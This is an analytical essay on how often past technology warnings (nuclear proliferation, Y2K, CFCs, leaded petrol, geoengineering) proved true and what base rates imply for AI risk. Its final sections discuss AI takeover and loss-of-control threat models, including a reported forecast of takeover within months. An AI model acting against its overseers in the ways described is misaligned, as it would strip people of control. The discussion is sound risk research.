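Nuclear weapons spread less than predicted for different reasons, depending on the forecast. Most of the countries that forecasters in 1963 wrongly expected to build a bomb didn't want one, whereas several on the CIA's 1975 list wanted one and failed to get it. The faulty premise that rich countries would want the weapons ranks first among the causes here, because the famous prediction of 15 to 25 nuclear states depended mostly on those countries. If American protection is what kept West Germany and Japan from wanting the bomb, deliberate prevention would rank first instead.

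The year 2000 problem prompted two warnings. The warning about payrolls and bills was right, and repairs prevented most of the trouble. The one about blackouts relied on an estimate of chip failures that was more than a thousand times too high. Deliberate prevention ranks first among the explanations because engineers found real faults in essential systems and could reproduce them. Quiggin would reverse the ranking, and the experience of the countries that started late isn't clear enough to rule out his view.

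The table can't be used to estimate how often warnings rest on false beliefs, even though a faulty premise is the main cause in four of the nine cases. That count depends on how the cases are divided. Splitting the year 2000 problem in two would make it five of ten, and merging the two physics scares would make it three of eight. The cases also overlap, since supersonic airliners and CFCs threatened ozone through similar chemistry, and they are included because they are famous. Even if the nine cases were independent and picked at random, a result of four in nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

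### When each cause worked

Deliberate prevention worked best where a few people controlled something scarce, or where a substitute was cheap. To stop South Korea from building a bomb, the United States had to pressure only one government, which needed reactors, a plutonium plant and loans from abroad. Banning CFCs in spray cans was easy because butane cost less. When the legal alternative cost more, some Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 despite the Montreal Protocol.

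In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds similar conditions in a wider set of bans. Bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision. Bans on human cloning have held because very few people want it. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code crosses borders easily, and drug bans have failed for decades because demand is strong. Sandberg adds that none of the bans in the set was completely effective.

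Preventing harm didn't always require control of a scarce input. Millions of separate owners had to make the year 2000 repairs, and they acted because most of them would have suffered from their own neglect. Biologists observed the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA even though the method was cheap and had no good substitute. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months, and a small profession that depends on public grants and reputation can manage that more easily than a permanent ban. Scarcity isn't sufficient either, since Pakistan obtained enriched uranium after the United States decided that Afghanistan was more urgent.

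Physics, as well as policy, helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Sandberg points out that people were lucky that a nuclear bomb needs rare materials and costly refining. If someone could have set off a chain reaction with household ingredients, there would have been no rare materials for inspectors to monitor or export controls to restrict.

Market economics stopped projects whether or not they were dangerous. Airlines rejected supersonic aircraft because they were too expensive to run, and would have done so even if the aircraft had been harmless to ozone. But this constraint works only on people who need to make money. Britain and France built Concorde anyway, and governments build nuclear weapons without expecting a profit.

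People found faulty premises early when they could test them easily and safely. Bethe did a calculation, and Rowe and Martin fed bacteria to mice. Forecasters of nuclear proliferation could check their premise almost as easily against the example of Canada, but Healey overlooked it. Tests can also mislead, as laboratory measurements did for a few years about supersonic aircraft and ozone. An easy test helps most when the danger depends on one or two quantities, as the ignition of the atmosphere did. The decisive test for mirror bacteria could itself be dangerous, because it would require making some.

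Technical difficulty mostly delayed dangerous technologies. Sandberg discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conjecture that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is technically possible. Nobody can check this, since a technology that has not appeared may still appear later. But a delay can be enough to prevent harm if something else intervenes in the meantime. Iraq's centrifuges were still empty when a war ended the programme. In 1977 governments agreed to ban the military use of weather modification while cloud seeding was still unreliable, and nobody has made it useful in war since.

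### Technologies left unused despite strong incentives

Researchers can also test a warning by looking for technologies that people wanted but did without. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, began collecting such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case qualifies if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group finds candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, so its cases can't be used to estimate how often people hold back either. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

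*Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023) is about a proposal to cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Heninger estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Climate scientists did most of the resisting. Until 2006 they avoided even publishing on the subject, and only one or two papers appeared each year. The ozone chemist Paul Crutzen published on it that year despite the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Most climate scientists still opposed the idea, so governments rarely paid for research. Environmental groups, sometimes working with indigenous groups, campaigned against individual experiments. Researchers proposed two outdoor tests of stratospheric particles between 2010 and 2023, and neither took place.

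Heninger doubts that the usual objections explain why countries have held back from geoengineering. These include the excuse it would give governments to keep burning fossil fuels and the lack of an international body to control it. But large countries often act without waiting for international rules. They seem to hold back mainly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, and opponents stop the experiments that could show it. If the fear is mistaken, stopping the experiments keeps anyone from finding out. The restraint may not last. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025) report that interest in geoengineering is growing as the effects of climate change intensify, and they warn of new ecological and security threats.

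Resistance to nuclear power started among people who lived near proposed plants. Protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and similar local campaigns grew into national organisations. *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) traces the resistance in four countries. In the United States, regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. Italians voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident and again after Fukushima, and Germany's government decided to close its reactors after Fukushima. France's government announced its nuclear programme without a public or parliamentary debate. Protests there achieved little, and France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

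Regulation and market economics are hard to separate in the American case. Hansen and Tickner blame expensive credit and weak demand for the collapse in reactor orders in the mid-1970s, and Heninger blames regulation for the rising cost. Both are probably right, because expensive credit adds most to the cost of a plant when construction takes much longer. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost, so the technology need not be so expensive, though wages and experience differ too. Industries usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that nuclear engineers lost much of that chance after 1970. Protests from fifty years ago may therefore be part of the reason a utility today rejects a reactor as too expensive.

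Richer customers can change the economics of nuclear power again. Technology firms are now among the main backers of new American reactors, which they want for powering data centres, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). The paper predicts public opposition if people living nearby carry the risks and receive little of the money.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine protects them. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until after regulators had approved several by the ordinary route. The resistance came from medical ethics, enforced by the review boards that must approve research on people. A board gets the blame if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but not for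 deaths that a faster vaccine would have prevented. Managers deciding on computer repairs before 2000 faced the same lopsided incentive.

The size of the loss is very uncertain. AI Impacts puts it at many thousands of lives in its summary, but at 100,000 to a million in the table in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Scientists also argued fiercely during the pandemic about what challenge trials could contribute (Abo, Jamrozik and colleagues, *Strategic and scientific contributions of human challenge trials for vaccine development*, 2023). Such trials are rare in any case, with only about 30 beginning each year, or 2% of infectious disease studies, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice.

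### Paths untaken, and whether they were worth taking

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that technological restraint is more common than people think. Governments considered or started roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons that would have scattered "death dust". Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage. Maas has listed about 160 possible cases of restraint, many of which still need analysis.

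Maas thinks historians undercount restraint because weapons that nobody built get less attention than weapons that somebody did. When a government drops a project because of its risks, people later assume that the technology could never have worked. Motives for restraint were often mixed, or had little to do with danger. Officials fought over budgets, for example, and English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Governments and companies found it easier to give up a technology when it took many years to develop with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it.

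One objection is that people gave up these technologies because they were worth less than they seemed, and some of Maas's examples are open to it. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine, but weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation. AI Impacts lists nanotechnology as a plausible case of a valuable technology not pursued, but investors had little to gain from a molecular assembler that nobody knew how to build.

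AI Impacts regards a version of this objection as the main reason to doubt its own findings, because a technology can be worth trillions to the world but little to anyone who could build it. Heninger estimates that geoengineering would bring a single large country a net gain of around $10 billion a year, a hundredth or less of the benefit to the world. The global benefit also depends on how much harm climate change will do. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, describes turning against even research into it after concluding that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies. With nuclear power, Heninger calculates that Americans could save $16 billion a year by moving a fifth of their electricity from coal to cheaper reactors. If the reactors replaced natural gas, which now supplies more American electricity than coal does, the direct saving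 would be close to nothing. Most of the remaining benefit is cleaner air and a cooler climate, which a power company can't sell. A vaccine maker might not have earned much more by finishing two months sooner, either.

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, takes the objection further. It argues that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal and gas do the same job, and that the real test is nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. The entrepreneur Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the argument can't be disproved if people judge a technology's value by whether anyone built it. Maas makes a similar complaint in *No True Scotland* about theorists who exclude every society whose technology took an unexpected path.

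Judging a technology's value by something other than the outcome avoids this problem. CFCs were selling well when Molina and Rowland published their warning, so they were not worthless. South Korea's government risked its alliance with the United States to get plutonium, which suggests that it valued a bomb highly, but it still gave in. The objection therefore applies well to grey goo and supersonic airliners, and partly to geoengineering, but not to CFCs or South Korea's bomb. Mechanize has a better point about the countries that moved first, since outside pressure did not stop any of the first five nuclear powers.

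## How often past warnings proved true, and what that says about AI

Two surveys offer better evidence of how often warnings prove true than any set of famous cases. In each, researchers checked a list of past alarms, almost all about health and the environment, against later science.

### Counting true and false warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur studied 31 cases from Edward Lawless's 1977 book about technologies that caused public controversy in the United States. The cases dated from 1948 to 1971 and included fluoridated water, the insecticide DDT, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. Mazur wanted old cases because scientists had had decades to find out which warnings were right. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's resulting book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

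That means 58% of the 31 alarms were valid. Lawless didn't pick them at random from all the alarms of the period, and even if he had, with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning would prove true. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Isolated warnings were true more often than those that appeared when the news was already full of health scares. The amount of coverage made no difference, even when sources or journalists had worked to get more of it, so heavy publicity is no reason to believe a warning or to dismiss it as hype.

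These signs are less reliable than they look. Mazur found them by searching the same 31 cases, and anyone who searches a small set for patterns will find some that are due to chance. Resources also points out that Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) looked doubtful by Mazur's signs, yet DDT did serious harm to birds. Carson was writing as a journalist and a citizen, not as a research scientist, and her book came out soon after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

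The second survey began with the opposite suspicion, that governments regulate too many harmless things. When the European Environment Agency was preparing a volume on neglected warnings, its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation.

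Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a compulsory label, and later evidence showed with at least 67% confidence that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases qualified, including the swine flu vaccination of 1976 and the sweetener saccharin. From 1977, American manufacturers had to label saccharin as a possible cause of cancer because it gave rats bladder tumours. Scientists later concluded that the way it causes these tumours does not apply to people. Hansen and Tickner's full list breaks down as follows:

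| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Harmless in one respect but not in others | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution that could create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism |
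| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and colleagues concluded that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution. The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, replied that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. In some cases, Cox said, they had treated a statistical association between a substance and a disease as proof that the substance caused the disease. In others, they had treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, or counted an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin in the soil was dangerous. Cox argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under such criteria, so the survey might have missed false positives.

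At least one entry supports Cox. The list gives homocysteine, a substance in the blood, as a real cause of hardened arteries, but in later large trials, lowering people's homocysteine with vitamins did not prevent heart attacks. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and say they described their method openly so that others could repeat it.

Cox's criticism weakens the count of 28 real risks more than the count of four false positives, since most of the doubtful cases would move to the unresolved group. The definition of a false positive is a bigger reason why there are only four, because showing that something is harmless is very hard. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. The definition also leaves out alarms that didn't lead to government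 restrictions, such as the MMR scare, a clear false alarm that frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children. But we can't add all 11 unregulated alarms to the four, because they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women.

The results of the two surveys can't be meaningfully combined, because they cover different kinds of cases. Lawless collected controversies, while Hansen and colleagues collected accusations of needless regulation. The thalidomide warning is missing from the Hansen list because nobody accuses it of having been needless. Adding Mazur's 18 valid warnings out of 31 to the 28 real risks among the 32 cases that Hansen and colleagues could settle as real or false would give 46 out of 63, or 73%, but that figure would mean nothing. Four of the 88 accusations on the Hansen list held up, which doesn't show what share of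 all warnings were false.

The two surveys also overlap. Seven of the 88 entries cite Mazur's book as a source. Both surveys include DDT, mercury and the sweetener cyclamate, all three of which RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) names among Mazur's cases. The cranberry scare is in both too, but as a false alarm in one and an unresolved case in the other. Depending on how the unresolved cases alone turn out, the share of real risks among the 64 cases that Hansen and colleagues call real, unresolved or false could be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

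The surveys show that warnings about ordinary hazards are quite often right. They provide much less evidence about warnings of mass death or the collapse of civilisation, because they include hardly any such cases.

### Leaded petrol

Neither survey could include warnings from before the Second World War that people overrode. The best-known is the one about leaded petrol. In 1921 Thomas Midgley of General Motors, who later helped invent CFCs, found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and the fuel went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers who handled the pure additive at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died, some after violent hallucinations, and dozens more fell ill. Several cities and states banned the fuel.

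The US surgeon general called a conference on leaded petrol in Washington in May 1925. Manufacturers of the lead additive argued that it was dangerous only in concentrated form and that nobody had shown harm from the diluted fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about the exhaust. He predicted that lead would poison the public so gradually that nearly every car would be burning leaded petrol before anyone noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, also opposed the fuel.

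The manufacturers suspended sales while a committee of experts examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 the committee reported finding no good grounds for a ban. But it also warned that a study lasting a few months could not detect slow damage, and asked the government to pay for longer research. Sales resumed, and the government left that research to the industry for the next four decades.

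Henderson was right about leaded petrol. After the United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% in four years. By then researchers had linked even low levels of lead to lower intelligence in children. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

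Someone listing false alarms in 1935 could reasonably have included the warning about leaded petrol. Millions of people had been driving on the fuel for years without obvious harm, and an official committee had looked into it. Anyone who judged the warning by the harm visible so far would have missed that it was true, but they could have recognised it by Mazur's main sign, a scientific source at a recognised institution.

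### Failed predictions of doom

James Lewis, of the think tank CSIS, argues in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that the panic over AI is the latest in a series, and that the earlier ones all proved wrong. In 1964 the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. In the early 1970s people wrote that the earth could not sustain four billion people, and it now has eight billion. Mueller adds warnings about war. H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was "close at hand". The diplomat Joseph Grew was certain of a future war with the Soviet Union, and the historian Arnold Toynbee thought that a series of ever more intense wars had not reached its climax with the Second World War.

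Past failed predictions of catastrophe are a reason to start out sceptical of a new one, though they don't disprove it. For a century, informed people have predicted the end of civilisation with arguments that persuaded their contemporaries, and none of them has been right. Lewis argues that such predictions would keep coming even if there were no danger, because frightening stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, companies and commentators have learned to exploit this, and the internet gives everyone a platform. If so, another prediction is little evidence of danger, even when its argument is persuasive, since the earlier arguments were persuasive too. Lewis adds that acting on exaggerated fears also does harm, because needless rules slow economic growth and hurt poorer people most.

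This is a good reason to begin with a low probability, but we can check how low. Suppose there have been 100 separate predictions of doom and all of them failed. Laplace's rule, applied earlier to nuclear war, gives the next one a chance of

(0 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2) ≈ 1%

A different starting assumption would halve this estimate, and the predictions weren't independent, since dozens were about the same feared war. But even a 1% chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of about 80 million lives, so the failure of every past prediction doesn't justify ignoring the next warning.

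Some past warnings were not complete failures. Lewis includes a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and points out that covid killed 7 million in three years. But that figure covers only the deaths governments reported. The World Health Organization estimates that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was not far off. Lewis also exempts nuclear war, which he considers a real threat to human existence. Mueller's list includes a warning from the British prime minister and others after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. They were wrong about that, and about poison gas being the cause, but the next war killed tens of millions of Europeans.

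Other predictions failed partly because people believed them. In 1966 India bought 18,000 tonnes of high-yielding wheat seed from Mexico because its government was afraid of famine, and its harvests soon rose sharply. The predicted famine didn't happen, but anyone who calls the warning a false alarm has to show that India would have had enough food without the seed and the research behind it.

Still other items on the usual lists were fears of local harm, not predictions of doom. Some Victorian doctors worried that the shaking and speed of trains might drive passengers mad. New Yorkers in the 1880s rightly feared overhead electric wires, which were killing people.

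Any of these lists is open to Scott Alexander's objection that the other side can answer with leaded petrol, tobacco and the painkiller OxyContin. We therefore need to know which kind of case is more common. Mazur's figures for ordinary health hazards show slightly more true warnings than false ones, but nobody has properly counted warnings about the end of the world.

Some people who are worried about AI have proposed counting how often past warnings proved true. They want a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. It would record who made each claim, and in particular whether they were building the technology and whether their argument could have survived careful scrutiny at the time. Many of the people now warning about AI build it, which might distinguish them from the critics of trains.

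The cases in the earlier sections allow a crude test of the proposal, and the results might disappoint its supporters. Teller worked on the bomb, Berg planned the experiment with tumour-virus genes, and Drexler wanted somebody to build assemblers. All three gave early warnings about their own fields, and none of the harms they described has occurred. Programmers were partly right about the year 2000. Johnston, Molina, Rowland and Henderson, who warned about other people's products, were broadly right about the chemistry. The set is far too small to show that outsiders predict better, but it does suggest that the builders' involvement matters less than what happens after the warning. Teller's and Berg's colleagues found ways to test the fears, and within a few years they had good evidence that the premises were wrong. The dataset would therefore also need to record whether anyone tested each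 warning, and what they found.

It would also need one for motive. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current, saying it was dangerous. Edison seems to have believed his own warnings, but he also had a lot of money at stake.

### Rival reference classes for AI

Past warnings are only one group of cases to which we might compare AI. In 2023, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected several other groups in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* and worked out how often disaster followed in each. The aim was to estimate the chance that AI that surpasses people in general ability would cause human extinction within 50 years. The figures below are weighted averages of the estimates for four of these groups.

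| What AI is compared with | What the figure measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A new species much more capable than the others | Share of other species that died out because of it | 6.69% |
| Past inventions that looked threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 3.94% |
| Consumer products such as cars and medicines | Share with a serious defect | 2.29% |
| Known threats such as asteroids and supernovas | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

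The first figure is more than a thousand times the last, and each class is a reasonable comparison in some ways. Arguments about dangerous AI are usually about intelligence in general, so they should also apply to the arrival of intelligent animals, especially humans. But animals die out for biological reasons, such as hunting and habitat loss, which may have little to do with machines. Asteroids are a natural comparison because people say they could also end humanity, and scientists have measured how often they strike. But an asteroid doesn't pursue goals and can't respond when people try to deflect it.

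Even within one class, the answer depends on seemingly minor choices, such as how to average the estimates. The estimates for new species range from zero to 67%. Their ordinary average is 6.69%, but their geometric mean, which gives less weight to the highest values, is 0.52%.

The class of threatening inventions has a further weakness. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate comes from a rule like Laplace's, which starts by counting half an extinction. With *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the rule gives the next invention a 0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1) chance of causing one. Grouping past inventions into seven broad kinds gives 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6%, while counting 80 separate inventions gives 0.5 ÷ 81, or about 0.6%. These are close to the highest and lowest figures Freitas-Groff reports for the class, and the tenfold gap between them depends largely on how finely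 one divides history.

Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The estimates of how much of humanity's resources AI might come to control are much higher, between 5% and 60%, because clever species, companies and governments have often taken over resources without killing everyone else.

Another approach is to count disasters instead of warnings or inventions, as the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt does in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event each year. Larger disasters are proportionally rarer, so the chance of one that kills 10% is about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years. All 11 events were epidemics, wars or famines. No new technology has directly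 caused a disaster on that scale, and Steinhardt takes this as a reason to worry less about AI.

But Steinhardt also finds that many drivers of past disasters could copy themselves, adapt or coordinate in groups. Most new predators do not wipe out their prey, because the prey evolve defences or become so scarce that the predators starve. Humans wiped out many large mammals partly because they could hunt together and eat something else when one species ran low. AI systems can copy themselves, and people can train them to coordinate. Steinhardt therefore adds a personal estimate of 10% for AI to the 5% from history, so two thirds of the 15% total comes from a judgement about AI.

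The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* takes the opposite view. It argues that people and organisations will stay in control of AI, as they have of other technologies, and that treating it as humanlike leads to the wrong safety measures. If that is right, electricity is a better comparison than the arrival of humans. But the two sides disagree about whether AI will stay under human control, and choosing either comparison assumes the answer.

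In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that no past events are similar enough to human extinction from AI to be used to estimate its probability. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents because new drivers resemble earlier ones. Elections and wars are harder to predict this way, and human extinction from AI is even less like anything that has happened before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that animal extinctions are no guide to whether people could build an AI that surpasses them or lose control of it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament they describe, AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the forecasters.

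We also can't just trust whoever has forecast best in the past, because a forecaster who greatly exaggerates rare disasters can still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. By one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

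They are right that none of these numbers should be treated as a measurement, and that a government should be able to explain its reasons for a costly rule. But their objection applies equally to people who are confident that AI is safe. If no reference class fits, the long list of failed prophecies doesn't fit either, and Lewis's certainty that the warnings are nonsense has no better basis than a forecast of 10%. Freitas-Groff more usefully answers the complaint that each side will just pick its favourite class by pointing out that comparing the classes at least shows what someone has to believe to get a high or low number.

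### What a base rate can and cannot settle

A base rate is only a starting point, and evidence about the case itself should then move it. Bayes's rule gives the size of the move. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if the disaster is coming than if it isn't. Suppose researchers run a test on advanced AI systems, and a bad result is ten times as probable in a world heading for disaster as in a safe one. Someone who starts at 4%, roughly the figure for threatening inventions, has odds of 4 to 96, or about 0.042. A bad result multiplies those odds by ten, to 0.42, a probability of 29%. If the result is good, and a good result is ten times as probable in a safe world, the probability falls to 0.4%.

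| Starting class | Before the test | After a bad result | After a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and similar threats | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| Threatening inventions | 4% | 29% | 0.4% |
| More capable species | 7% | 43% | 0.7% |

Two people who see the same bad result can therefore still disagree by a factor of hundreds. The starting class also determines how much more evidence each of them should ask for. To reach a 50% chance of disaster, someone starting at 4% needs evidence with a total likelihood ratio of 24, which is less than two such test results. Someone starting at 0.005% needs a ratio of about 20,000, or more than four results. The results would also have to be independent, so five laboratories running the same flawed test would not provide five pieces of evidence.

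The likelihood ratio of ten is invented. Nobody can measure the real one by comparing worlds in which AI caused a disaster with worlds in which it didn't, so people have to judge the strength of each piece of evidence, and they will often disagree about that as much as about the reference class. The formula is still useful because using it makes them say where they disagree. It also requires both the base rate and the evidence about AI systems, however low the base rate or frightening a test result.

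Base rates can also rule out some extreme positions. More than half of the warnings Mazur studied were valid, so alarms about technology are not always false. And predictions of the end of the world have failed so often that a vivid scenario and a few distinguished supporters are not enough to show that the next one is probable.

But a base rate can't show why the predicted harms did not occur. Grey goo and the worst damage to the ozone layer would both count as catastrophes that never happened, although technical difficulty prevented the first and a treaty prevented the second.

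## Whether the same causes could prevent harm from advanced AI

Past warnings can suggest how seriously to take a new one, but whether advanced AI causes a catastrophe will depend on whether something prevents it. *Advanced AI* means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, and their near successors. People fear two main harms from it. *Loss of control* means AI systems acting against the wishes of the people responsible for them, so extensively that nobody can stop or reverse it. *Large-scale misuse* means people using AI to kill many others or cripple essential services, for example with an engineered disease or a cyberattack. Preventing one harm may not prevent the other, since an AI system that always obeyed its users could still help a terrorist carry out an attack.

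Some warnings are now about the very near future. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Mowshowitz adds that many people are sceptical.

### What is still difficult

Technical difficulty stopped anyone from building Drexler's assembler, but it has not stopped companies from building capable AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks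 on their own, found it in 88 hours.

AI also speeds up research on AI itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR thinks Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed. Lifland and colleagues, who make forecasts at the non-profit AI Futures Project, now expect AI to be able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. Before METR's report, even the boldest forecaster among them gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. Since one report moved their forecast this far, another could move it back, as happened with the predictions of ozone loss.

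Some of the things that could make AI dangerous are still hard to do. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human help, though it may be able to soon. Misuse often involves physical work that a computer can't do. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood but made nobody seriously ill, partly because it used a harmless vaccine strain. Such difficulties still protect people, but less so if an attacker can ask an AI system for expert advice.

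The difficulty of controlling AI systems makes harm more likely, because companies can build capable systems before anyone knows how to make them reliably do what people want. With grey goo, the difficulty was in building the dangerous machine itself.

### The money behind AI

Airlines rejected supersonic aircraft because they cost too much to run, but investors have so far wanted more AI. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, by Bloomberg's count, five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mainly on data centres and the equipment and energy for them.

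The spending could still fall. Because of the building boom, Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than their businesses bring in. If customers paid less than investors expect, lenders would hold back and companies would cancel data centres. That would slow AI down, but new owners could buy the existing chips and buildings cheaply. After the telecommunications crash of 2001, other companies bought bankrupt firms' fibre-optic cables and used them to carry growing internet traffic. Governments might also keep paying for AI for military reasons, as they do for nuclear weapons.

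Liability could make recklessness expensive, as it did for companies that neglected their computers before 2000. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, so even a strict liability law would give it only a hundredth of the incentive it should have to avoid the damage. Liability should work better against smaller and more frequent harms, which a company can afford to pay for and a court can trace. Governments could also require insurance, although no insurer could cover the worst cases.

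Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also reward caution. In the "Race to the Top" Amodei describes, Anthropic adopts a safety practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it, and rivals then adopt the practice to avoid losing staff. Slowing down did not immediately hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day the company announced a training delay and a short waiting period for new models (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and these were small sacrifices. Investors might react differently to a delay that let a competitor overtake the company.

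### Laws and promises

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law, sets strict requirements for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Since August 2025 it has also required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, but its rules mostly concern the chatbot's output. In the United States, California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, though this may change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January.

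None of these laws limits how capable an AI system may be or how fast a company may improve it. The AI Futures Project argues that the American government could already make companies slow down with little preparation, which would mean that the obstacle is political.

International agreements are weaker still. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out, the Paris Call has no penalty for not joining.

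The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Like the one that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, it may help stop a misunderstanding from getting worse, but it doesn't prevent the incidents themselves.

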